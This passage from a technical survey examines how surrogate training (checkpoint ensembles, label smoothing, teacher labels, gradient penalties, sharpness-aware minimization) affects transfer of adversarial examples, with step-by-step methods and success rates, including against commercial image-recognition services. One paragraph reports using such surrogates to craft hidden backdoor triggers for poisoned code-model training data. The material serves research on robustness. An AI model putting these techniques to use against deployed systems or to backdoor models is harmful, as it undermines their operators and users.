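Raw curvature does not always rise with training, though. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) describes a small network trained on 30 points in two dimensions, some with wrong labels. Curvature around the points changed a lot in the early epochs, then decreased after the network had overfitted. By then all the points were on the side of the boundary that matched their labels, and further training mostly made the network more confident, which lowers curvature as described earlier.

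*The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) measures smoothness by how fast successive input derivatives grow in size. λ is positive for functions with sharp, fine structure and negative for smooth ones. In networks trained on MNIST and a two-dimensional toy dataset, λ tracked the growing complexity of the decision boundary during training. The experiments examined classifier accuracy and calibration, not transfer attacks.

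A useful next step would be to repeat the experiment in which Gubri and colleagues moved the learning-rate cut, this time measuring how steady the input gradient is after each epoch. If smoothness causes the peak in transfer, the gradient should become steadier just after each cut and less steady as transfer declines.

### From flat weights to smooth inputs

Weight sharpness would be better evidence if flat weights guaranteed smooth input gradients. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) partly connects the two through the network's first layer, where the weights multiply the image.

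Let $h=W_1x$ be the result of this multiplication and $f$ the network's output. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{W_1}f=(\nabla_hf)\,x^{\top},\qquad \nabla_xf=W_1^{\top}\,\nabla_hf.$$

Both gradients contain $\nabla_hf$, so the sensitivity to the image is limited by the sensitivity to the weights:

$$\lVert\nabla_xf\rVert\le\frac{\lVert W_1\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\lVert\nabla_{W_1}f\rVert.$$

If the network fits its training data almost perfectly under a squared-error loss, the sum of the eigenvalues that Gubri and colleagues measured approximately equals the average of $\lVert\nabla_Wf\rVert^2$ over the training images. Flat weights therefore imply a small gradient with respect to the weights, which limits the gradient with respect to the image.

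The limit also depends on the size of the first layer's weights. If the sum of the eigenvalues halves during training while $\lVert W_1\rVert$ doubles, the limit on $\lVert\nabla_{W_1}f\rVert$ falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$, but the limit on $\lVert\nabla_xf\rVert$ rises by the same factor. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) makes this criticism of a related bound, whose scaling factor varies so much that the bound can rise or fall with sharpness, depending on the experiment.

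The more basic difficulty is that the inequality limits how steep the network's output is, not how much the gradient turns between nearby images.

*On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey, 2023) relates weight sharpness to the derivative of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) found that average curvature in the weights and the size of the loss's input gradient rose and fell together as networks became wider. Both results make a link between smoothness in the weights and smoothness in the input plausible, but they too concern first derivatives with respect to the input, whereas the smooth-surrogate hypothesis concerns second derivatives.

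### Combining copies from one training run

An attacker who saves many copies of a surrogate doesn't have to choose just one. In 2025, Li, He and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training*, averaged the input gradients of many saved copies, or checkpoints, at each step of the attack. They give checkpoint $t$ the weight

$$p_t=\frac{e^{-k\,\text{gap}_t}}{\sum_j e^{-k\,\text{gap}_j}},$$

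where $\text{gap}_t$ is the network's accuracy on its training images minus its accuracy on separate validation images, and $k$ is 1 in the experiments. A large gap is a sign of overfitting. The method works as follows.

1. Discard checkpoints whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value.
2. Rank the others by weight, from highest to lowest.
3. Keep the top checkpoints until their weights add up to 98%.
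4. At each attack step, average the gradients of the chosen checkpoints equally and move the image along the signs of the result.

The team tested this on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, comparing a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs with an ensemble of two convolutional networks and two transformers, all fully trained.

| Surrogates | Average success, four convolutional targets | Average success, four transformer targets |
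|---|---|---|
| Four fully trained architectures | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny checkpoints | 91.1% | 61.8% |

Checkpoints from one convolutional network were much better than the ensemble against other convolutional networks, but slightly worse against transformers. Adding checkpoints from a small transformer removed this weakness. The attack also needed little data. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained on only 5,000 images, none of them in the targets' training data, produced adversarial examples that fooled the targets 98.4% of the time.

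Li and colleagues attribute the results to overfitting. They think a network first learns patterns that the task requires and that other networks also learn, then picks up details specific to its own data and architecture. They did not measure smoothness. Averaging could also help by cancelling some of the roughness that differs between checkpoints, as Wu and colleagues' account of noise suggests.

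The choice of checkpoints affected transfer beyond the effect of averaging. Checkpoints chosen by accuracy gap gave an average success rate of 61.2% across the eight ImageNet targets, compared with 54.3% for checkpoints chosen uniformly at random. Adding the most overfitted checkpoints to the ensemble reduced transfer, which is consistent with the decline that other researchers saw late in training.

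On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues also compared 40 checkpoints of one ResNet-18 with 40 fully trained networks, ten from each of four architectures. Attacks using the checkpoints succeeded 99.9% of the time, and attacks using the fully trained networks succeeded 98.2% of the time. Both rates are too close to 100% to show how large the advantage of early checkpoints would be on a harder dataset.

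## Soft labels

Early stopping keeps a network from fitting its training labels too closely, while soft labels change the labels so that even a fully trained network need not put all its probability on one class. Results on soft labels seem to conflict. Adversarial examples transferred much better from surrogates trained on another network's probabilities, but worse from surrogates trained on smoothed labels, even though label smoothing made the surrogates smoother.

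### Four kinds of label

Image datasets usually come with one-hot labels, which give the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A network would need infinitely large scores to match such a label exactly, so training always pushes its predictions toward higher confidence.

With $m$ classes, label smoothing assigns probability $1-s$ to the true class and $s/(m-1)$ to each of the others, where $s$ is a fixed number. A teacher label is the list of probabilities that an already trained network, the teacher, assigns to the image.

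Mixup and CutMix change the image as well. Mixup averages two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$, along with their labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and weights the two labels by area.

A picture of a cat from CIFAR-10 could have any of these labels (the teacher's figures are invented):

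| Label | Cat | Dog | Truck | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, $s=0.1$ | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Teacher | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| CutMix, with 30% of the area from a truck | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

### Smoother surrogates that transfer worse

Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix, each at five strengths. They also tried Cutout, which blanks out part of the image but keeps the one-hot label. Label smoothing lowered the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and stronger smoothing lowered it further. Yet with a budget of 8/255, the attack success rate against a CIFAR-10 ResNet50 fell from 79.9% with an ordinary surrogate to 47.5% with a label-smoothed one ($s=0.1$).

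The other targets showed the same pattern. Recall that ordinary surrogates averaged 81.1% on CIFAR-10 and 27.1% on ImageNette in untargeted attacks at this budget. The altered surrogates did worse:

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, weakest setting | CIFAR-10, strongest setting | ImageNette, weakest setting | ImageNette, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 50.4% | 52.9% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
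| Mixup | 59.9% | 33.5% | 17.5% | 9.9% |
| CutMix | 48.1% | 19.1% | 13.8% | 7.9% |
| Cutout | 80.3% | 65.4% | 26.4% | 23.2% |

Lower accuracy does not explain the weaker transfer, since the strongest CutMix setting raised CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 94.4% to 95.9% and had the lowest transfer success of all. The pattern also held for two of three commercial image-recognition services. At 16/255, label smoothing reduced untargeted success from 52.2% to 33.6% on Alibaba's service and from 53.8% to 43.0% on Baidu's. On Amazon's, where attacks rarely worked, success fell only from 13.4% to 12.0%.

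Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to lower gradient similarity. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients and those of an ordinary VGG16 was 0.141 for an ordinary surrogate, 0.103 with Cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing, 0.036 with CutMix and 0.035 with Mixup. The three methods that change the labels reduced the similarity far more than Cutout, which changes only the images. In their account, label smoothing makes the surrogate smoother, but the benefit is too small to make up for the poorer direction of its gradient.

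The benefit may also be smaller than the eigenvalue suggests. Label smoothing makes a network less confident, which on its own should raise curvature, as in the earlier two-class example. The measured drop in the eigenvalue therefore probably comes from scores that change less steeply with the input, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it to smaller gradients. But a smaller gradient can still change direction just as much between nearby images.

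### When the target has the same training

If mismatched gradients were the whole problem, a label-smoothed surrogate should do well against a label-smoothed target. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ResNet18 surrogates and VGG16 targets on CIFAR-10. In the next table, a matching surrogate is one trained with the same method as the target.

| Target's training | Gradient similarity, ordinary surrogate | Gradient similarity, matching surrogate | Untargeted success, ordinary surrogate | Untargeted success, matching surrogate |
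|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 0.022 | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.160 | 69.3% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | 0.056 | 0.064 | 79.5% | 54.6% |

The matching surrogate's gradient was more similar to the target's in all three cases, but that surrogate fooled the target less often. Roughness could explain this for Mixup and CutMix, because both mostly made CIFAR-10 networks less smooth. If so, the Mixup result is good evidence for the smooth-surrogate hypothesis, since a fourfold advantage in gradient similarity did not make up for the rougher gradient.

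By these measurements, the label-smoothed surrogate was smoother and slightly better aligned with its target, but its adversarial examples transferred less well, so roughness cannot explain the result for label smoothing.

One possible reason is that PGD works poorly on label-smoothed networks. Zhang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with AutoAttack, a combination of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Under AutoAttack, label smoothing reduced success against the ordinary ResNet50 at 8/255 only from 62.9% to 54.3%, with overlapping error bars. Compared with PGD, AutoAttack transferred worse from the ordinary surrogate but better from the label-smoothed one. The choice of attack mattered less on ImageNette, where average success under AutoAttack still fell from 25.8% to 10.3%.

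Mixup may also be one reason vision transformers tend to be poor surrogates. Their usual training includes strong data augmentation, and Zhang and colleagues found that attacks transferred better from transformers trained without it. But those transformers also used a different training algorithm and had no pre-training on a larger dataset, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Mixup.

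### Labels from a teacher

In *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022) argue that one-hot labels describe most images poorly. A papillon looks somewhat like other small dogs, and a photograph of a cat may also show a pillow. A network trained only to name the true class need not fully learn such features, although other networks may respond to them. "Dark knowledge" is an established term for the information about wrong classes in a teacher network's probabilities.

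Their method has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on one-hot labels, or download one, to serve as the teacher.
2. Combine training images with CutMix.
3. Run the teacher on each mixed image and use its probabilities as the label, discarding the usual CutMix label.
4. Train a new network from random weights to match these labels.

If $t_k$ is the teacher's probability for class $k$ and $p_k$ the new network's, training minimizes

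$$-\sum_k t_k(\tilde x)\,\log p_k(\tilde x).$$

The mixing matters because a teacher puts almost all the probability on one class for images it was trained on. A ResNet18 teacher's labels were almost one-hot on the CIFAR-10 training set, but roughly 40% were clearly softer on CutMix versions of the same images.

Yang and colleagues tested ResNet18, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 surrogates on CIFAR-10, each with a teacher of the same architecture. They attacked ordinary versions of the other two architectures using single-step FGSM with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The average success rate was 58.7% for surrogates trained with one-hot labels, 59.2% with teacher labels on the original images, and 81.5% with teacher labels on CutMix images.

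An experiment on ImageNet separated the effect of the labels from that of the images. The surrogate was a ResNet18, and the targets were three ordinary networks and six defended systems. The attack ran for ten steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and combined momentum with random changes to the image.

| Training images | Labels | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One-hot | 60.4% |
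| Cutout | One-hot | 58.4% |
| Mixup | Mixed | 53.5% |
| CutMix | Mixed | 52.0% |
| CutMix | Teacher | 78.3% |

The two CutMix surrogates differed only in their labels, but their success rates were 26 percentage points apart. With the standard mixed labels, Mixup and CutMix made transfer worse, as Zhang and colleagues found. The two studies therefore agree about mixed labels, and the apparent conflict is between the results for label smoothing and those for teacher labels.

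On ImageNet, teacher labels also helped without any mixing. Yang and colleagues blended them with one-hot labels in different proportions, and attacks transferred best when no one-hot labels were used. In face recognition, teacher labels alone raised the success rate of impersonation attacks on ArcFace, a widely used model, from 60.6% to 69.9%, and adding CutMix raised it to 76.8%. The gain from teacher labels alone was smallest on CIFAR-10, where the labels were almost one-hot.

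The choice of teacher made a large difference. A DenseNet121 surrogate averaged 60.0% on the nine ImageNet targets with one-hot labels, 79.6% with a DenseNet121 teacher and 90.2% with a ResNet18 teacher. DenseNet121 was the worst of the three teachers for every surrogate, and Yang and colleagues do not settle what makes a good teacher.

A slightly robust teacher is especially useful for targeted attacks. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet18 with a budget of 0.1, then used its labels to train a student model in the ordinary way. Targeted attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded 46.2% of the time when crafted on the teacher and 63.1% when crafted on the student. Across the target models, the student's success rate was 6.9 to 18.1 percentage points higher. An attacker who already has a robust teacher can train the student with roughly as much compute as ordinary training takes.

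Zhao and colleagues tested the method independently with a ResNet-50 surrogate and plain PGD at 16/255. The success rate rose from 79.6% to 95.7% against DenseNet121 and from 72.7% to 90.8% against VGG19, but only from 21.2% to 27.3% against ViT. An adversarially trained surrogate did better than the student in the same test, reaching 99.1% against DenseNet121 and 63.1% against ViT.

### Do teacher labels make the gradient smoother?

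Zhao and colleagues write that training with "soft annotations" has been "shown to yield a smoother model", citing the dark-knowledge paper by Yang and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues measured neither smoothness nor gradient similarity, and they explain their results by the features that the surrogate learns. The label-smoothing results do support the claim that soft labels make a model smoother, at least as measured by the largest eigenvalue, but adversarial examples from those surrogates transferred worse.

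Some of the confusion may come from the word "smooth", which researchers also use to describe a network's output probabilities. Wu, Wang and Chen, for example, observe that robust networks "tend to produce smoother and well-calibrated outputs", and design soft labels to imitate those outputs. Training on soft labels makes a network spread its probability more evenly almost by construction, but it does not necessarily make the network's input gradient steadier.

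Soft labels can also make a network look more robust without making its gradient steadier. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) compares networks fine-tuned on one-hot labels with networks fine-tuned on labels that reflect how human annotators divided their judgments. After an attack, the soft-label networks had about half the loss of the one-hot networks, and their loss rose more slowly with each attack step. But their accuracy still fell to 1%, compared with 0% for the one-hot networks. A less confident network has a lower loss when it is wrong, so the lower loss may mostly reflect lower confidence. The experiment did not test transfer.

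The FGSM results are more informative about how teacher labels help, because FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image. The jump from 58.7% to 81.5% on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from a better gradient at that point. Less of the noise that Wu, Zhu and colleagues describe could explain the improvement, as could features shared by the surrogate and target.

Multi-step attacks may gain more from soft labels than single-step attacks do. Against Inception-v3 on ImageNet, teacher labels with CutMix raised the ResNet18's success by 9 percentage points with FGSM (from 47.3% to 56.3%) and by 19 with a multi-step momentum attack (from 62.0% to 80.9%). We would expect this if the surrogate's gradient also became a better guide further from the clean image, although the two attacks differ in other ways too.

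### Which wrong classes are close

Label smoothing and teacher labels both lower a network's confidence, but only teacher labels distinguish between the wrong classes. This difference could reconcile the results. If $z_k$ is the network's score for class $k$, $p_k$ its probability and $y_k$ the label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k-y_k$. Training therefore lowers $z_k$ when $p_k>y_k$ and raises it when $p_k<y_k$.

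Suppose that a partly trained network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.9 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.0025 for each of the other eight classes. The values of $p_k-y_k$ then depend on the label as follows:

| Label | Cat | Dog | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | −0.1 | 0.08 | 0.0025 |
| Label smoothing, $s=0.1$ | 0 | 0.069 | −0.009 |
| Teacher | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an image shows a cat that looks more like a dog than a truck, label smoothing pushes the dog score down and the truck score up until the two are equal. This removes the information about which class the cat resembles more, which the teacher label keeps.

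The attacker later uses the same formula, but with a one-hot label and with respect to the image:

$$\nabla_xL=\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_xz_k.$$

If a network has fitted the smoothed label exactly, the attack pushes the image away from "cat" and towards all nine wrong classes equally, with a weight of 0.011 each. If it has fitted the teacher label exactly, "dog" has a weight of 0.08 and the other eight have only 0.0025 each, so the attack mostly pushes the image towards "dog". An ordinary target model is likely to confuse cats with dogs too, so it should be more vulnerable to the perturbation made with the teacher label.

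The effect on gradient similarity is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose the two networks have the same ten score gradients $\nabla_xz_k$, all of equal length and at right angles to each other, and the target divides its remaining probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions as the teacher. The cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is then 1 with teacher labels and 0.82 with label smoothing.

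This falls well short of explaining the measured drop from 0.141 to 0.047, so label smoothing must also change the score gradients themselves. The simplified case also doesn't explain why teacher labels are better than one-hot labels, since an ordinary surrogate that confuses cats with dogs in the same proportions would also have a cosine of 1. Teacher labels may be better because they give each small probability a fixed value, whereas one-hot training keeps pushing the dog score down, so the small probabilities that remain depend on chance and on how long training lasts.

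The same reasoning applies to mixed labels. If CutMix pastes part of a truck picture onto a picture of a cat, the label gives "truck" a probability proportional to the pasted area, even if that area contains only road. It gives "dog" zero, even if the cat looks like a dog. A teacher's probabilities instead depend on what the mixed image shows. This could explain why CutMix went from harmful to helpful when a teacher's labels replaced the standard ones.

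Neither study tested this reconciliation, because Zhang and colleagues did not use teacher labels and Yang and colleagues did not use label smoothing. A direct test would train one surrogate on a teacher's labels and another on flattened versions of them, which keep the teacher's probability for each image's true class and divide the rest equally among the wrong classes. Both surrogates would then learn from the same images and equally confident labels. If transfer depends on information about similar classes, the surrogate trained on flattened labels should have a gradient less like the target's, and its adversarial examples should transfer worse, even if it is just as smooth.

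## Penalizing roughness during training

Adversarial training and soft labels both change the training data, which can alter the features a surrogate uses, so their effect on transfer is hard to attribute to smoothness alone. A more direct test leaves the data unchanged and adds a penalty to the training loss. Researchers have tried penalties that reduce the slope of the loss with respect to the image and penalties that flatten the loss around the weights. Both kinds made surrogates smoother and usually improved transfer, but the smoothest surrogates did not always produce the examples that transferred best.

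### Four penalties

Zhang and colleagues compared four methods:

| Method | What training minimizes | What it keeps small |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient regularization | $L+\lambda\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert_2$ | The slope of the loss with respect to the image |
| Jacobian regularization | $L+\lambda\lVert\nabla_xz\rVert_F$ | The slopes of all the class scores with respect to the image |
| Explicit gradient regularization | $L_{\text{train}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\rVert_2^2$ | The slope of the training loss with respect to the weights |
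| Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) | $\max_{\lVert\nu\rVert_2\le\rho}L_{\text{train}}(\theta+\nu)$ | The worst training loss near the current weights |

Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, $z$ is the list of class scores, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Jacobian, $\nabla_xz$, is a table that contains the slope of each class score with respect to each colour value.

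None of the formulas contains the input curvature itself, because second derivatives take a lot of compute to calculate during training. Zhang and colleagues justify the input gradient penalty by approximating the Hessian as the product of the gradient with itself, $gg^{\top}$. The largest eigenvalue of this product is $\lVert g\rVert^2$, so a smaller gradient should mean lower curvature.

The approximation can be far off. In the earlier two-class network with linear scores, the true curvature is $p/(1-p)$ times the squared gradient, so the curvature is 9 times as large at a probability of 0.9 and 999 times as large at 0.999. Making the scores less steep lowers both the curvature and the squared gradient. But training can also reduce this penalty just by making the network more confident, which shrinks the gradient without making its direction steadier.

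The ripple example suggests a better reason to expect smoothing. In $L_F=x_1+0.15\sin(10x_2)$, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.15 but contributes slightly more than half of the gradient's average squared length. Removing ripples therefore lowers the penalty while only slightly worsening the network's fit to the data.

Jacobian regularization is harder for a model to satisfy just by becoming more confident, because the slopes of the scores don't depend directly on the probabilities. It still limits the length of the loss gradient to $\sqrt2$ times the norm of the Jacobian. Inside one linear piece of a ReLU network, it also limits the curvature of the loss to half the square of that norm. This curvature limit doesn't cover the jumps in slope between pieces, although smaller slopes leave less room for large jumps.

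The two weight-space methods affect the input gradient only indirectly. SAM would ideally find the worst weights within a distance $\rho$, but in practice it estimates them with a single step:

1. Compute the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights.
2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ along that gradient, which raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new weights.
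4. Return to the original weights and take a normal training step using the second gradient.

SAM computes two gradients per step, which doubles the compute needed for training. For a small $\rho$, the loss it minimizes is roughly $L_{\text{train}}+\rho\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\rVert_2$, which is close to explicit gradient regularization except that the gradient norm is not squared. The two methods still produced very different surrogates.

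### Smoothness and transfer compared

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 surrogates from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ImageNet-trained ResNet50 surrogates on ImageNette. They tried five strengths of each method and kept clean accuracy above 90%. All four methods generally lowered the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, and more so at stronger settings. The input penalties lowered it much more than the weight-space methods, especially on CIFAR-10, and their results varied less between random seeds. Flattening the loss around the weights therefore smooths the input gradient only weakly.

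This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of the input penalties, because they shrink the gradient by design and the eigenvalue depends on the gradient's size as well as its steadiness.

The next table gives PGD success rates at 8/255, averaged over four targets per dataset. The similarity column gives the average cosine similarity between a CIFAR-10 surrogate's gradients and those of an ordinary VGG16.

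| Surrogate's training | Gradient similarity | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNette, untargeted | ImageNette, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 81.1% | 46.1% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| Input gradient penalty | 0.139 | 95.0% | 68.5% | 67.9% | 41.2% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 94.1% | 77.7% | 69.8% | 45.8% |
| Explicit weight-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 90.5% | 49.1% | 31.4% | 12.6% |
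| SAM | 0.196 | 97.1% | 77.7% | 52.1% | 24.7% |
| SAM and input gradient penalty | 0.153 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 52.7% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 98.4% | 87.0% | 77.3% | 52.1% |

The input gradient penalty provides some of the best evidence for the smooth-surrogate hypothesis. The penalized surrogate was trained on the same data as the ordinary one, its gradients were no more similar to the target's, and it was slightly less accurate (92.8% versus 94.4%). Yet the penalty raised the success rate of targeted attacks on VGG16 from 12.7% to 20.6% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, from 32.7% to 62.8% at 8/255, and from 53.5% to 86.7% at 16/255. The gain was much larger at the two higher budgets, as we would expect if smoothness keeps the gradient useful over longer distances.

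The comparison with SAM is evidence against the stronger claim that the smoother of two surrogates always transfers better. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods in 24 cases per dataset, covering four targets, three budgets, and both targeted and untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, SAM was better than the input gradient penalty in 23 cases and better than the Jacobian penalty in 18, although both penalties made the surrogate smoother than SAM did. On ImageNette, SAM was worse than the input gradient penalty in 21 cases and worse than the Jacobian penalty in all 24.

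SAM also led on CIFAR-10 when AutoAttack replaced PGD. At 8/255, average untargeted success was 88.7% for SAM, 84.9% for the input gradient penalty, 80.2% for the Jacobian penalty and 65.7% for the ordinary surrogate. However, the error bars for the three penalized surrogates overlapped on most targets.

### What SAM adds besides smoothness

SAM surrogates also had gradients more like the target's. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients and those of an ordinary VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.196, while the input gradient penalty left it almost unchanged. This difference should matter most for small perturbations, because the gradient changes direction less over a short distance. At 4/255, untargeted success averaged 59.5% with the input gradient penalty, 74.2% with the Jacobian penalty and 75.9% with SAM, the same order as their gradient similarities. At 16/255,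 all three were above 98%.

An attacker can't measure how closely a surrogate's gradients match those of a hidden target, so Zhang and colleagues looked for training methods whose gradients resemble those of many other networks. They compared networks of the same architecture trained in different ways. Only SAM matched the gradients of every other method more closely than ordinary training did. They expect this to carry over to other architectures because angles between gradients obey the triangle inequality.

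That inequality is too weak to show much here. If a SAM network's gradient is 60° from an ordinary network's, and the ordinary network's is 80° from the target's, the SAM network's could be anywhere from 20° to 140° from the target's. The direct measurements are more convincing. SAM, the Jacobian penalty and the two combined each raised the average cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients for all six kinds of VGG16 target the team tested, including adversarially trained and label-smoothed ones.

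It is unclear why SAM has this effect. Zhang and colleagues point to a theoretical result that relates SAM to Bayesian learning, which averages over many plausible networks instead of choosing one. Attacking a single SAM network might then resemble attacking an ensemble, where the peculiarities of individual networks partly cancel out. They call this explanation speculative.

Image size may help explain the reversal on ImageNette. Changing every colour value by 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.7 but a 224-by-224 image 12.2, so smoothness may matter more for the larger images. The settings may also have put SAM at a disadvantage. On ImageNette, the reported SAM surrogate used a $\rho$ of 0.2, the smallest of the five values tested, and the team applied SAM only while fine-tuning a network after ordinary training.

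### Combining SAM with an input penalty

Because SAM and the input penalties have different strengths, Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with SAM plus an input penalty. On CIFAR-10, SAM with the Jacobian penalty reached 98.6% against ResNet50 at 8/255, compared with 79.9% for ordinary training. It also raised gradient similarity more than either method alone. On ImageNette, both combinations performed about equally well and beat the individual methods by a wide margin.

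Untargeted attacks on a label-smoothed VGG16 succeeded 96.9% of the time when the surrogate was trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty, compared with 72.3% for the ordinary surrogate. SAM with the input gradient penalty did best on the commercial image-recognition services, raising untargeted success at 16/255 from 52.2% to 93.4% on Alibaba's, from 53.8% to 63.8% on Baidu's and from 13.4% to 28.4% on Amazon's.

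In another experiment, the team continued training a SAM surrogate with ordinary SGD at a high, constant learning rate, saved copies along the way and attacked the copies together. Using several copies normally improves transfer, but average untargeted success at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 fell from 76% to 70%. When the extra training also used SAM, success rose to 81%. Ordinary SGD had apparently moved the weights out of a region that was good for transfer, and averaging over the copies did not make up for the loss.

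### A larger neighbourhood

SAM's main setting is $\rho$, the size of the neighbourhood over which the training loss must stay low. Suppose a network could settle in either of two minima, where the loss has different curvatures with respect to the weights:

| Minimum | Curvature | Training loss | Worst loss within $\rho=0.05$ | Worst loss within $\rho=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.91 |
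| Wide | 2 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.14 |

Ordinary training favours the narrow minimum, and so does SAM with a $\rho$ of 0.05. Only the larger neighbourhood makes the wide minimum preferable.

Gubri and colleagues found that surrogates benefit from unusually large neighbourhoods. With the standard $\rho$ of 0.05, SAM raised average success on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 from 56.6% to 77.3%, already better than the best early-stopped copy. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 surrogate, it raised success only from 13.3% to 18.7%. They then tuned $\rho$ for transfer on CIFAR-10, using separate images and models, and chose a much larger value, reported as 0.3 in the main text and 0.4 in the appendix.

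They also tested several variants, including these:

- Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights that ordinary training passes through in its last quarter, which tends to give a flatter solution.
- LookSAM computes SAM's extra gradient only once every five steps.
- AGSAM scales the neighbourhood to the size of the weights, so that merely rescaling them matters less, and uses only part of one of SAM's gradients.

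With ResNet-50 surrogates and ten targets per dataset, the results at 4/255 were:

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.06% | 17.81% | 1 |
| SWA | 60.26% | 20.83% | 1 |
| LookSAM, large neighbourhood | 77.49% | 34.92% | 1.2 |
| SAM, large neighbourhood | 85.50% | 48.75% | 2 |
| AGSAM, large neighbourhood | 85.72% | 53.14% | 2 |

On ImageNet, SAM with a large neighbourhood came close to slight adversarial training (49.74%) with half the training compute. On CIFAR-10, it was 23 percentage points better with a quarter of the compute.

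SAM and slight adversarial training have similar averages on ImageNet, but their results differ greatly by target. SAM did better against VGG19 and the four ResNet-type targets, which resemble the ResNet-50 surrogate, and worse against the other five. Against a separately trained ResNet-50, SAM succeeded 85.7% of the time and slight adversarial training 76.3%. Against ViT, the rates were 4.0% and 17.4%. An attacker who expects a transformer would therefore do better with a slightly robust surrogate.

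Higher surrogate accuracy does not explain the gains. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 69.8% after ordinary training, 70.3% after SAM with the standard neighbourhood and 67.9% with the large one. The large neighbourhood also lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by about one percentage point, although it did not change accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Not every method that constrains the weights helps. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, and Gubri and colleagues tried seven strengths of it on three sizes of ResNet. The best strength for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates was the one used to train the targets, while the smaller ResNet-18 did better with a weaker one. Since stronger weight decay never improved on these settings, SAM's benefit must come from something more specific than restricting the network.

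Gubri and colleagues think SAM keeps the weights out of the narrow minima that they blame for the decline in transfer late in training. They didn't measure the input curvature of their SAM surrogates or how similar the surrogates' gradients were to the targets'. Their results therefore show that SAM improves transfer, but not how much of the gain comes from smoother input gradients.

SAM may also help in attacks on code models. In *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a surrogate model to design hidden triggers for poisoned training data. The attack's success fell by 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points when they trained the surrogate without SAM.

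### Vision transformers

The vision transformers that made better surrogates in the earlier comparison also differed in their training algorithm, which was SAM. Zhang and colleagues used publicly available ImageNet transformers, with and without SAM, to attack six convolutional networks, some of them adversarially trained. With PGD at 16/255, the results were:

| Surrogate | Clean accuracy | Success against DenseNet121 | Average success, six targets |
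|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84.5% | 37.6% | 38.9% |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 80.2% | 69.9% | 60.6% |
| ViT-B/32, standard | 80.7% | 35.7% | 39.3% |
| ViT-B/32, SAM | 73.7% | 55.8% | 55.0% |

Adversarial examples from the SAM versions transferred much better, even though those models were less accurate. But the SAM versions also lacked the standard versions' pre-training and strong augmentation, so SAM may explain only part of the improvement.

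### Adapting the surrogate during the attack

An attacker who downloads a finished surrogate may not want to train it again. A cheaper option is to adjust its weights briefly for each batch of images. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, do this by solving

$$\max_{\delta}\,\min_{\theta}\,\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\tau L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

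where $\tau$ sets how much weight the clean images get. The perturbation raises the surrogate's loss while the changing weights lower it, much as in adversarial training, but for only a few steps and only on the images under attack. "Bilevel" refers to a second optimization around this one, which learns a good starting point for the perturbation. The full procedure is as follows.

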